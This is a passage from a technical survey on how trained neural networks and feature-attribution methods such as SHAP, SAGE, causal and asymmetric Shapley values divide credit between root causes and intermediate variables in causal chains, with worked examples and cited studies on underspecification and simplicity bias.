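| Common causes of the cause and the target | Cause of interest | 0.063 | 0.280 |
| | Strongest common cause | 0.318 | 0.153 |
| | Irrelevant column | 0 | 0.089 |

LIME and the networks of other depths gave similar results. In the first two cases, the cause of interest scored barely higher than columns of random numbers. Ashrafi Asli attributes the root cause's low score to screening off. Breuer and colleagues also report a small score for a root cause with a large effect, in a perceptron trained on a different graph.

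The thesis is weaker evidence for screening off than the number of data sets suggests, because its equations have no noise terms. If each intermediate is an exact multiple of the root cause, a perfect predictor could use either. Similarly, if the target follows exactly from its only cause, a network could predict it perfectly without using the effects. The low scores would then depend on which of several equally good functions training found, perhaps on something as simple as which inputs had the largest range. In Vowels's model, every equation for a non-root variable has noise, so the best predictor is unique.

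The common-cause result may partly reflect differences in how widely the features vary. The causal shares depend only on the coefficients, while a SHAP score also grows with a feature's spread. The common causes have a standard deviation of 1, but the cause of interest is a weighted sum of them and can vary much more. It can therefore change the prediction a great deal even if its coefficient is small.

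When all the features were independent direct causes, the scores mostly matched the causal shares. One exception shows that networks can be highly accurate and agree with each other without having sensible scores. It had three causes with shares of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24, but SHAP gave them about 0.41, 0.10 and 0.48 at all three network depths. A logistic regression on the same rows recovered the correct shares. The first two causes were independent, with equal coefficients and equal spread, so they are interchangeable in the ideal function and the causal graph can't explain why one scored four times as high as the other.

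### When there are hundreds of redundant inputs

Vowels trained the network on thousands of rows, with at most eight inputs. Learning to ignore a variable is harder with more inputs and fewer rows. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) built 3,450 prediction tasks from simulated causal models, some of them nonlinear. Each task had 1,000 rows and between 40 and 1,000 possible inputs. They trained six kinds of model on all the inputs, then again on only the target's Markov blanket, taken from the true graph.

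A perfect predictor would do equally well both times, but the trained models did not:

| Model | Median reduction in error with the blanket alone |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 24% |
| TabICL | 18% |
| TabPFN | 12% |
| XGBoost | 4% |
| LASSO | 2% |

Error here means root mean squared error. LASSO, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and XGBoost, which builds trees, already do some feature selection, so removing the redundant inputs helps them little. The perceptron has no such mechanism, and its median improvement suggests that redundant variables had been affecting its predictions, or at least making the useful relationships harder to learn.

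For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed data, Wan and colleagues give the exact cost. With n training rows, p inputs that include the whole blanket, and noise variance σ², estimating the weights adds an expected squared error of

σ²p / (n − p − 1).

If the Markov blanket contained 20 variables and another 380 were redundant, a model trained on 1,000 rows using all 400 inputs would have a squared error 67 per cent above the smallest possible, compared with 2 per cent using only the blanket. For Vowels's first run, with 6,000 training rows and eight inputs, the formula gives an increase of only 0.13 per cent, which helps explain why that network's scores agreed so well with the ideal function. Wan and colleagues also find that the blanket brings little benefit with fewer than 200 inputs.

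These results measure accuracy, so they don't show which redundant variables a network used. A network may be more likely to use a root cause that correlates with Y at 0.92 than an unrelated column, but the average error doesn't show which one it used.

### Networks trained on simulated causal models

Vowels suggested testing transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. TabPFN and TabICL are transformers for tables. Their developers train them on millions of synthetic prediction tasks, after which they can use the rows with known targets in a new table to predict the missing ones, without further training. TabPFN's error still fell by a median of 12 per cent when Wan and colleagues gave it only the Markov blanket, even though its synthetic tasks come from structural causal models and could have taught it which columns to ignore.

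TabPFN's internal representations contain information about causal structure. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) describes a decoder that learns to reconstruct causal graphs from these representations, and finds the information concentrated in the middle layers. But a network could represent a causal link without using the cause in its predictions.

Experiments that alter the network's internals come closer to testing what it uses. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that, on two synthetic data sets, switching off one attention head had a much larger effect than switching off any other. Attention heads are the components that pass information between parts of the table. This result identifies an important component, but it doesn't show whether the prediction relies on causes, intermediates or effects.

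In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) changed the attention of a trained TabPFN, without changing its weights, so that it favoured variables selected with a causal graph. They tested it on synthetic data distributed differently from the labelled rows. The probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one rose by 0.011 on average, while a random graph brought no improvement. The gain is small, but it suggests that TabPFN does not fully use the causal structure on its own, even after training on simulated causal models. Other work, such as *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023), builds causal knowledge into the training instead.

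## When do equally accurate networks rely on different links of the chain?

In Vowels's nine-variable model, every intermediate variable has its own noise, so only one function has the lowest error, and the trained network came close to it. If the root cause determines an intermediate variable exactly, many functions share the lowest error. If it does so almost exactly, many functions have errors so close to the lowest that a realistic amount of data can't separate them. Which function the network learns then depends on things that have little to do with the causal graph, such as the units of measurement, the starting weights and when training stops.

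### An intermediate without noise

Suppose soil moisture follows exactly from water, so M = X, and yield is still Y = M + noise. Then x and m are always equal, so the function f(x, m) = ax + (1 − a)m makes the same prediction for a given field whatever the value of a. The function uses only moisture when a = 0 and only water when a = 1. Both versions have an expected squared error of 1, and more data of the same kind would not change this, because the data determine the regression function only on the line m = x.

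The two functions make different predictions when something breaks the link between water and moisture. If a field gets x = 2 units of water but the farmer drains it to m = 0, the average yield is 0. The function that uses moisture correctly predicts 0, while the one that uses water predicts 2.

Training still has to end at one particular function. Suppose M = 2X and the yield has no noise, so that Y = M. A linear predictor w₁x + w₂m is then perfect whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. For each row, the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of that row's inputs, (x, 2x), so each step of gradient descent moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Weights that start at zero therefore end at (t, 2t) for some t, and the condition t + 4t = 2 gives t = 0.4. Water gets a weight of 0.4 and moisture 0.8.

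This predictor's squared weights sum to 0.8, the smallest sum of any perfect predictor. The sum is 1 for the predictor that uses only moisture and 4 for the one that uses only water. In a field with x = 1, water contributes 0.4 to the prediction and moisture contributes 1.6, or 80 per cent.

In general, if M = cX, moisture contributes c²/(1 + c²) of the prediction. With c = 1, that is half. If the farmer switches from centimetres to millimetres of water, the water values become ten times as large, c falls to 0.1, and moisture contributes only 1 per cent. Standardising both columns restores the even split. Duplicate columns also change the split, so four identical moisture sensors on the same scale as the water would together contribute 80 per cent.

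Other training procedures lead to other perfect predictors. If the weights start at 1 for water and 0 for moisture, plain gradient descent ends at 1.2 and 0.4, because it moves the weights only along the direction (1, 2). Adam, a variant that scales each weight's steps by the typical size of its recent gradients, moves both weights equally, so they go from zero to ⅔ each. A small penalty on the absolute size of the weights, as in LASSO, leaves a nonzero weight only on moisture.

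The same effect could explain the root cause's very low SHAP score in Ashrafi Asli's noiseless data. Plain gradient descent from small weights could give an intermediate a score about 90 times the root cause's simply because the intermediate's values were spread nine or ten times as widely.

### From linear models to multilayer perceptrons

Part of this argument applies to networks of any depth. In the first hidden layer, the gradient for each unit's incoming weights is also a sum of multiples of the input rows. If M = 2X in every row, training can again change these weights only along (1, 2). A network that starts with very small first-layer weights therefore ends up as a function of x + 2m alone. In the training data x + 2m equals 5x, so the network has to compute 0.4(x + 2m) to predict 2x. This is the linear solution again, at least within the range of the training data.

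Ordinary starting weights are random and not very small. Training on the data doesn't change the part of each hidden unit's starting weights that is at right angles to (1, 2), so two networks with different random seeds can make the same predictions for every field in the data but different predictions for the drained one. A penalty on squared weights gradually shrinks this part, since shrinking it doesn't affect the fit to the data.

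The argument fails if the intermediate is a curved function of the root cause, because the rows no longer lie on one line. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simplified network that can represent curves. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and only the second layer learns. If the network has more hidden units than training rows, it can fit all the rows exactly in many ways, and gradient descent starting from zero again selects the one with the smallest second-layer weights.

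The function each network learns depends on its fixed, random first layer. In the limit of very large networks and data sets, two such networks have the same error on new data, but their functions differ almost as much as that error allows. In one example from the analysis, a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, triples its error but hardly affects another network with a different first layer. Fully trained perceptrons also adjust their first layer, so this result suggests how they behave but does not prove it.

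### An intermediate with a little noise

Real intermediates usually have some noise. Let X have variance 1, as before, and let M = X + noise of variance 0.01 and Y = M + noise of variance 1. The best predictor is again f(x, m) = m, and it is unique. But a function that uses only water (X) has a mean squared error of 1.01 instead of 1.00. Even a separate test set would need about 1,600 rows for the difference between the two errors to be twice its standard error.

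The weights are just as hard to estimate, because only the small part of M that doesn't come from X can be used to separate their effects. In a linear regression on both, the standard error of M's weight is therefore 1/√(0.01n), where n is the number of rows. It is about 1.0 with 100 rows and 0.1 with 10,000. M is the direct cause and its true weight is 1, but with 100 rows an estimate of 0 would not be unusual. The standard error of the sum of the two weights is only 0.1 with the same 100 rows.

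According to Wan and colleagues' formula for the error added by estimating weights, a regression on both variables with 100 rows has an expected error of about 1.021 on new data, and a regression on water alone has 1.020. Leaving out the only direct cause therefore doesn't reduce expected accuracy at this sample size.

Gradient descent also affects which link a network relies on. Starting from zero, it first raises both weights together, because water and moisture are almost equal. This brings each weight to about one half and the error to 1.0025. It then shifts weight from water to moisture, but about 400 times more slowly. If the first stage takes 10 steps, the second takes about 4,000 and reduces the error by only a quarter of one per cent. Early stopping, a common practice that ends training once the error on held-out data stops falling, would probably end it before much weight had shifted.

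If the starting weights differ, early stopping preserves most of that difference. A penalty on squared weights also favours splitting the weight between inputs, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. The table shows the result of training a linear model on unlimited data. Its last column gives the error if moisture keeps its variance but is no longer related to the water, for example because the farmer has installed drains and pumps.

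| Training | Weight on water | Weight on moisture | Error | Error after the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end, no penalty | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Penalty of 0.01 × sum of squared weights | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.001 | 1.22 |
| Penalty of 0.1 × sum of squared weights | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.005 | 1.45 |
| Stopped after the first stage, from (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.003 | 1.50 |
| Stopped after the first stage, from (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.010 | 3.01 |

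The errors in the fourth column differ by at most one per cent, while those in the last column differ by a factor of three. A perceptron has many more weights, so the numbers would be different, but its first-layer weights also get a strong signal about the sum of water and moisture and a very weak one about the difference.

### What changes with the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They contrast this with cases where relying on the wrong variable improves accuracy on the training data. Income is such a variable on the farm, since even the best predictor of yield depends on it. But when moisture is almost the same number as water, how much a network relies on water is underspecified, and retraining can change it.

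D'Amour and colleagues' closest example to the chain comes from genetics. Neighbouring genetic variants are often nearly collinear, so it is hard to tell a variant that affects a trait from one that merely occurs alongside that variant. Analysts commonly sort the variants into clusters and keep one representative of each. Using UK Biobank data, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of pressure inside the eye, each with different representatives. All did about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied far more on subjects the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135, so picking a predictor for non-British subjects by its accuracy on British ones would have been little better than picking at random.

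They also retrained neural networks, changing only the random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation varied with how the images were altered, and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness.

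Another experiment comes closer to measuring reliance on a particular variable. The team fine-tuned five copies of BERT, an early language model, 20 times each to rate how similar two sentences are. The copies had been pretrained with different seeds. The team then measured whether each model rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as closer to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although they all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

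These systems are old and none of them learned from a causal chain, so the numbers do not transfer. But the experiments show that the seed alone can change how much a network uses a correlate of the target, even when its test score barely moves. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence about the causal structure. For example, if ten networks are trained on the nearly noiseless chain from small starting weights and all stop early, they will agree on weights of about one half, but this agreement does not show which variable acts on the yield.

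### Simple and prominent inputs

In the calculations so far, water and moisture both have a straight-line relationship with yield. When the shapes of the relationships differ, networks tend to use the input with the simpler one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data with two classes. One input separated the classes with a single threshold. Each of the others also separated them perfectly, but the classes alternated along it in five or seven bands, so a network needed several thresholds to use it.

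Shuffling an input's values across rows tests whether a trained network uses that input. Shuffling the simple input reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the banded inputs had no effect on its classifications, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple input reached 100 per cent accuracy, so they could learn to use the banded ones. The shuffling results held for several architectures and with penalties on squared weights.

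The networks still relied on the simple input even when it was less reliable than the others. Shah and colleagues added noise to it so that it allowed only 95 per cent accuracy, while each seven-band input still allowed 100 per cent. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached about 95 per cent on test data, and, as before, shuffling the simple input reduced them to guessing. They had classified at least 98 per cent of the training rows correctly, so they had probably memorised many of the rows where the simple input was misleading.

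This suggests that a network trained on a causal chain could depart from the perfect predictor even with plenty of data. Suppose a crop fails when the soil is too dry or too wet, and a good harvest raises income. Income then predicts the harvest by a simpler rule than moisture does, but only moisture predicts it exactly. A network might rely on income and ignore moisture, though the best predictor would need only moisture. No experiment above tested this case. In the artificial data, the inputs were also independent of one another within each class, unlike the links of a chain.

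Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data where one input needs a single threshold and another needs two. After training, the weights on the simpler input are larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) set out to define and establish the bias more generally for such networks, because earlier demonstrations had relied on specially built data sets.

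The loss function probably matters. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any row that the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. Once the network achieves this using the simple input, the loss provides no gradient for learning to use the others. Squared error still provides one as long as another input can explain part of the remaining error. The preference for the simple input therefore eventually disappears in a linear regression, but it may not in a perceptron whose training stops early.

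Scale also matters in networks. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the target from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with two features correlated at 0.6 within each class and encoded both in the same 100 inputs, multiplying one by a larger factor. They trained perceptrons on 3,200 rows, averaged over ten runs, and compared their decisions with those of the best possible classifier.

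When both features indicated the class correctly 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied too much on the one with the larger multiplier. When its multiplier was 64 times as large, they relied too much on it even if it was right only 85 per cent of the time. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and relatively weak in linear models. Hermann and colleagues prove, with some approximations, that very wide networks have this bias when their activation is max(0, s) but not when they lack a non-linear activation.

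The scale affected the linear model with weights of 0.4 and 0.8 above because, when M = 2X, many linear functions are equally good and the scale determines which one the model learns. Here the two features are only partly correlated, so a single linear function is best, and a linear model reaches it whatever the units if training lasts long enough. In practice the problem is worse for perceptrons, because the units can affect what they learn even when the best predictor is unique.

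A feature's reliability and availability can be hard to measure separately. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) studies shortcuts, mainly in linear networks, using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn. The kernel's top eigenfunctions are the patterns that such a network learns fastest. In the paper's experiments, a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another one. In a chain with several intermediates and effects, a network could rely on many features whose reliability and availability overlap in this way.

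Most of this evidence comes from classification, and much of it from images. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists evaluations beyond classification and methods for fields other than vision among the main gaps. Both gaps apply to predicting a continuous yield from a table of measurements.

### The range of reliance among good models

We can ask how much any accurate model could rely on a variable, rather than how much one trained network does. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a variable as its expected error after that variable is scrambled across rows, divided by its ordinary error. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. They then consider all models of some type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's.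 This is called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The lowest and highest reliance within the set form the *model class reliance*.

For a linear model, Fisher and colleagues derive a formula for reliance from the weights and covariances. With the nearly noiseless intermediate, it becomes

reliance on water = 1 + 2w₁(1 − w₂) / e

reliance on moisture = 1 + 2w₂(1.01 − w₁) / e,

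where w₁ is the weight on water, w₂ the weight on moisture and e the model's ordinary error. Four functions show how far the results can differ:

| Function | Error | Reliance on water | Reliance on moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.02 |
| ½x + ½m | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| x | 1.01 | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| 2m − x | 1.01 | 2.98 | 8.96 |

Among all linear functions with an error of at most 1.01, reliance on water ranges from about 1 to 3, and reliance on moisture from about 1 to 9. Both ranges start at 1, so an accurate function can ignore either variable, but not both. If the intermediate variable had no noise, neither range would have an upper limit, because a large positive weight on one variable could cancel a large negative weight on the other.

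Fisher and colleagues note that correlated inputs produce wide ranges of reliance, and they offer a conditional version that scrambles a variable only among rows where the other inputs are the same. Because moisture screens water off from yield in the chain, the conditional reliance on water is exactly 1 for every function, even f(x, m) = x, which depends only on water. This version tests whether water adds information about yield beyond what moisture gives, but not whether a given network uses water.

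A range can support conclusions about a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues used their range to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score, assuming that their set of models included one that relied on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

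The range of reliance is fairly easy to calculate for linear models. For neural networks, Fisher and colleagues describe this as an open problem, because it would require finding the most and least reliant of all accurate networks. The range must include the reliance of every accurate network already trained, so retraining with many seeds gives a lower bound on its width. Ordinary training from small weights is unlikely to reach functions such as 2m − x. Finding them would require deliberately training networks to rely on a chosen variable as much or as little as they can while staying accurate.

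## How do importance methods divide credit between a root cause and an intermediate?

Accurate networks can rely on different variables, but importance methods can give different results even for a single fixed function. In the farm example, SAGE gives water a quarter of the credit or none, depending on how we fill in the missing soil moisture. Several newer methods use causal knowledge to fill in missing values or to choose the order for adding features, and their results differ again.

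A slightly larger model than the farm brings out the differences. Breuer and colleagues trained a perceptron on data from what they call a mixed model, and published its equations:

X₁ = noise

X₃ = noise (standard deviation 2)

X₄ = X₁ + noise

X₂ = X₁ + X₄ + noise

Y = 0.3X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄ + noise

The other noise terms have variance 1. The published version also gives X₁ and X₃ non-zero averages, which make no difference if we measure every variable from its average. It gives the distribution of X₃ as N(0.5, 2) but doesn't specify whether 2 is the standard deviation or the variance. If it is the variance, the score of X₃ below falls from 4 to 2 and nothing else changes.

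X₁ is a root cause that acts on Y only through X₂ and X₄. Raising X₁ by one unit raises X₄ by 1 and X₂ by 2, so its total effect on Y is 2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6, the largest of any variable. But the best predictor, f = 0.3x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, does not use X₁.

### Three ways to fill in missing inputs

Let S be the set of features whose values we know, x_S their values in the row to be explained, and X_R the remaining features. All three removal rules average the output of f over values of X_R, but they draw those values differently:

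marginal removal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional removal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

causal removal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Marginal removal draws values for the removed features, X_R, from the data without regard to the values of the known features. Conditional removal uses values that usually occur with those known values, and causal removal uses the values that would follow if someone intervened to set the known features.

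Suppose we know only that X₂ is 2 above its average and need to fill in X₄. Marginal removal uses the average of X₄, which is 0. Conditional removal uses 1 on average, because a high X₂ usually comes with a high X₄. Causal removal adjusts X₄ only if a known feature affects it. It uses 0 here because X₄ is a cause of X₂, and forcing X₂ up doesn't change its causes. If we know instead only that X₁ is 1 above its average, conditional and causal removal both use 1 for X₄, because X₁ affects X₄.

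*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses causal removal to explain single predictions, as SHAP does. CAGE (Breuer and colleagues) uses it to divide a model's reduction in loss among its features, as SAGE does.

The word "interventional" can mislead here, because some writers use it for marginal removal, and it has that meaning in the widely used Tree SHAP software. Heskes and colleagues trace this usage to Janzing and colleagues, who argued that an algorithm's inputs are different things from the features in the world, so setting one input leaves the others with their ordinary distribution. Heskes and colleagues called their own values "causal" to avoid this confusion. Marginal removal needs no causal knowledge, so a reader can tell whether a paper uses the word in this sense by checking whether its method needs any.

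Marginal removal can also require predictions for cases that cannot exist. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, a fictional bank checks the credit of some applicants, and only those with bad credit can fail. Drawing the two features independently produces applicants with good credit who failed the check, for whom the example's predictor has no defined value. Causal removal has the same problem when it explains the rejection of someone who did fail, because it sets "failed" by intervention and lets credit vary freely, which makes half of the resulting applicants impossible.

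### The credit in the mixed model

The following scores are calculated from the published equations, for the best predictor and squared error. Knowing all the inputs lowers the expected error from 17.14 to 1, a reduction of 16.14. X₃ accounts for exactly 4 of this under every rule, because it is independent of the other inputs and f adds it as a separate term. That leaves 12.14 to divide among X₁, X₂ and X₄.

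Under causal removal, the worth of a set of features is 12.14 minus the mean squared difference between the full prediction and the prediction we can make from that set. In the table, n₂ and n₄ are the noise in X₂ and X₄.

| Known | Prediction under causal removal | What it misses | Variance missed | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | everything | 12.14 | 0 |
| X₁ | 2.6x₁ | 2.3n₄ + 0.3n₂ | 5.38 | 6.76 |
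| X₂ | 0.3x₂ | 2x₄ | 8.00 | 4.14 |
| X₄ | 2.3x₄ | 0.3x₁ + 0.3n₂ | 0.18 | 11.96 |
| X₁, X₂ | 2x₁ + 0.3x₂ | 2n₄ | 4.00 | 8.14 |
| X₁, X₄ | 0.3x₁ + 2.3x₄ | 0.3n₂ | 0.09 | 12.05 |
| X₂, X₄ | 0.3x₂ + 2x₄ | nothing | 0 | 12.14 |
| All three | 0.3x₂ + 2x₄ | nothing | 0 | 12.14 |

With three features, a given feature comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third. In a sixth of the orders it follows exactly one of the others, and in the remaining sixth exactly the other one. So

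φ(X₁) = ⅓ (6.76 − 0) + ⅙ (8.14 − 4.14) + ⅙ (12.05 − 11.96) + ⅓ (12.14 − 12.14) = 2.94

φ(X₂) = ⅓ (4.14 − 0) + ⅙ (8.14 − 6.76) + ⅙ (12.14 − 11.96) + ⅓ (12.14 − 12.05) = 1.67

φ(X₄) = ⅓ (11.96 − 0) + ⅙ (12.05 − 6.76) + ⅙ (12.14 − 4.14) + ⅓ (12.14 − 8.14) = 7.54

The same procedure with the other two removal rules gives the first two rows below. The last row uses a single order, with causes before their effects. Each row adds up to 16.14, apart from rounding.

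| Method | X₁ (root cause) | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 2.34 | 4 | 9.80 |
| Conditional | 2.26 | 4.00 | 4 | 5.88 |
| Causal | 2.94 | 1.67 | 4 | 7.54 |
| Asymmetric, in causal order | 6.76 | 0.09 | 4 | 5.29 |

All four rows describe the same function and data, but the root cause's score ranges from zero to the largest in its row.

Raising X₂ by one unit raises Y by only 0.3, but conditional removal also gives X₂ credit because a high X₂ is a good sign of a high X₄. Causal removal takes away more than half of X₂'s credit. Most of this goes to X₄, and the root cause gains only 0.67.

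### Why the root cause's share stays small

The calculation of φ(X₁) shows why causal removal adds so little to the root cause's credit. X₁ adds its full 6.76 only when it comes before both X₂ and X₄, which happens in a third of the orders. If only X₂ comes before it, X₁ adds 4.00 because it can still act through X₄, but if only X₄ comes before it, X₁ adds just 0.09. In the last third of the orders, both intermediates are already set from outside, so X₁ can't affect the prediction and adds nothing.

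In a longer chain, X₁ might cause X₂, which causes X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, the only direct cause of the target. If every coefficient is 1, the best predictor reads only Xₙ. Once any later feature is set, X₁ no longer affects the prediction, so X₁ gets credit only when it is set first. In a row where X₁ is one unit above its average and every later feature is one unit above its own average as a result, each feature gets 1/n of the credit, including X₁, which caused the whole deviation. If the farmer measured soil moisture at nine successive stages between the watering and the harvest, water would get a tenth of the credit for such a field, although its effect on the yield would be unchanged.

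The dilution is stronger when we average over rows. If each link adds noise of variance 1, the total reduction in error is n and the root cause gets 1/n of one unit, or 1/n² of the total. For the farm, n is 2, so water gets a quarter, as it did under SAGE. With ten links, the root cause gets one per cent. Conditional and causal removal give identical scores on this kind of chain, so knowing the causal graph does not help unless the graph also affects the orders.

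### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) change the weights on the orders in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. Their "distal" version counts only the orders in which known causes precede their effects. They combine this with conditional removal. In the mixed model, X₁ comes first and adds 6.76, then X₄ adds 12.05 − 6.76 = 5.29, and X₂ adds the last 0.09. The position of X₃ doesn't matter.

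The full prediction depends on four independent sources of variation (X₁, X₃ and the noise in X₂ and X₄), and each feature's score is the variance from the source that enters the graph at that feature. X₄ gets credit for what its own noise contributes, but not for what it passes on from X₁. Causal removal would give the same scores in this order because, without hidden common causes, observing a set of variables that includes all their causes gives the same predictions for the rest as setting those variables to the same values.

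Frye and colleagues also describe a "proximate" version, which puts effects before their causes. For the mixed model, it gives X₂ 10.14, X₄ 2.00 and X₁ nothing. Despite the name, it favours whichever feature lies furthest downstream, and here that feature has only a small effect on Y. Frye and colleagues use a variant of this order to test for discrimination, looking for influence of a sensitive attribute, such as gender, that does not pass through variables a user has declared legitimate. Putting those variables first gives them the credit for all the influence that does pass through them.

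Changing the weights gives up symmetry, the rule of equal credit for equal contributions. Frye and colleagues regard this as an advantage. If soil moisture followed exactly from water, the two would carry identical information, and symmetry would require splitting the credit evenly between them. Someone who knows that water causes soil moisture may prefer to give water all the credit.

The rule of zero credit for zero contribution still holds. Under conditional removal, however, it does not guarantee a zero to every feature that is disconnected from the model's output, contrary to Frye and colleagues' description. X₁, for example, gets 6.76 in the mixed model.

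Asymmetric Shapley values can be used with very little causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They averaged over all feature orders that put age, sex, native country and race before the eight other features, such as education and marital status, and made no other assumption about causal order. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. Frye and colleagues attribute about 3 percentage points of the network's accuracy to sex. This is a substantial share of what the features contributed, because the network was right 85 per cent of the time and always guessing the larger class would have been right 76 per cent of the time. Sex received this credit largely because it helps predict features such as occupation and working hours.

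Heskes and colleagues object that adding a causal arrow of zero strength can change the scores. Their example has the same structure as the bet on two coins, where the player wins if exactly one lands heads. For a winning bet, the prediction is ½ above average, and each coin gets ¼. If we declare that the first coin comes before the second, without changing any probability, the first coin gets 0 and the second gets ½.

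### What the direction of the arrows changes

To compare the methods, Heskes and colleagues take two correlated features and a function that depends only on the second, f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂. The expected value of X₂ for a given x₁ is αx₁. They keep this distribution fixed and vary the causal structure that produces it. The table shows the credit X₁ receives as a multiple of αβx₁. X₂ always receives the rest of the prediction.

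| Relation between the features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Neither the marginal nor the conditional scores change from row to row, just as neither changed when the farm's arrows were reversed. Asymmetric conditional scores distinguish some of the cases, but they still credit X₁ when it correlates with X₂ only because of a hidden common cause. Causal removal corrects this, but in a simple chain like the farm it gives the same result as conditional removal, and only the choice of orders moves more credit to the root cause.

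Heskes and colleagues illustrate the chain with bicycle rentals, where the season affects the temperature and the temperature affects demand. Suppose an autumn day and a winter day both reach 13 °C. A function that uses only the temperature predicts the same demand for both days, and marginal removal gives both predictions the same explanation. The other methods take into account that 13 °C is cold for autumn and warm for winter. For the winter day, they give the season a negative score and the temperature a larger positive one.

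Causal removal also lets us split each feature's score into a direct and an indirect part. Adding a feature replaces a random value with a known one, which changes the prediction directly. It can also change the values we expect for the features still missing, which changes the prediction indirectly. In a row of the mixed model where X₁ is 1 above its average and all the other noise terms are zero, X₄ is 1 above its average, X₂ is 2 above, X₃ is at its average, and the prediction is 2.6 above average. Causal removal gives X₁ a score of 1.25, all of it indirect. X₄ gets 1.10, of which 1.00 is direct and 0.10 is indirect, through X₂. X₂ affects no other feature, so its 0.25 is all direct. Marginal removal doesn't change the values expected for the missing features, so its scores have no indirect part.

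This requires more causal knowledge than an order but less than a full graph. In the R and Python software that *shapr* (2025) describes, users of asymmetric values sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. For causal values, they must also state whether hidden common causes explain the dependence within each group. If so, the software fills in a missing feature using only the earlier groups. Otherwise it also uses the known members of the same group, since setting one of them could change the others. A wrong answer can create or remove credit, as the last two rows of the table show.

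### Credit for arrows

*Shapley Flow* (2020) assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of its variables. It explains the difference between the predictions for two rows, one of which serves as a baseline. In a linear model, an arrow's credit is the sum of the effects along all paths that use it. For the row just described, with an average row as the baseline, the arrows carry the following amounts:

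| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| X₁ → X₄ | 2.3 |
| X₁ → X₂ | 0.3 |
| X₄ → X₂ | 0.3 |
| X₂ → prediction | 0.6 |
| X₄ → prediction | 2.0 |

The credit flowing into a variable equals the credit flowing out of it, so the arrows cut by any line separating the causes from the prediction add up to 2.6. The asymmetric and marginal methods disagree because they correspond to different lines. A line just after the root cause cuts two arrows, both from X₁, so X₁ gets all the credit, as in the asymmetric method. A line just before the prediction cuts the arrows from X₂ and X₄, which gives the marginal scores of 0.6 and 2.

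Scores for variables can also hide effects that cancel. In an example from census data, age looked unimportant under marginal, conditional and asymmetric scores. *Shapley Flow* shows that age affected the predicted income through several arrows, in opposite directions. This detail requires a complete causal graph and a way to calculate how each variable responds to its causes. The output is also longer, because a graph usually has more arrows than variables.

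### Explaining the target instead of the prediction

The methods so far all start from a function f. The do-Shapley value, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, leaves f out and defines

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ],

the average value of the target itself after an intervention on the features in S. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, prove that every feature that is not a cause of Y, direct or indirect, gets a score of zero. They apply the method to natural processes as well as to trained models.

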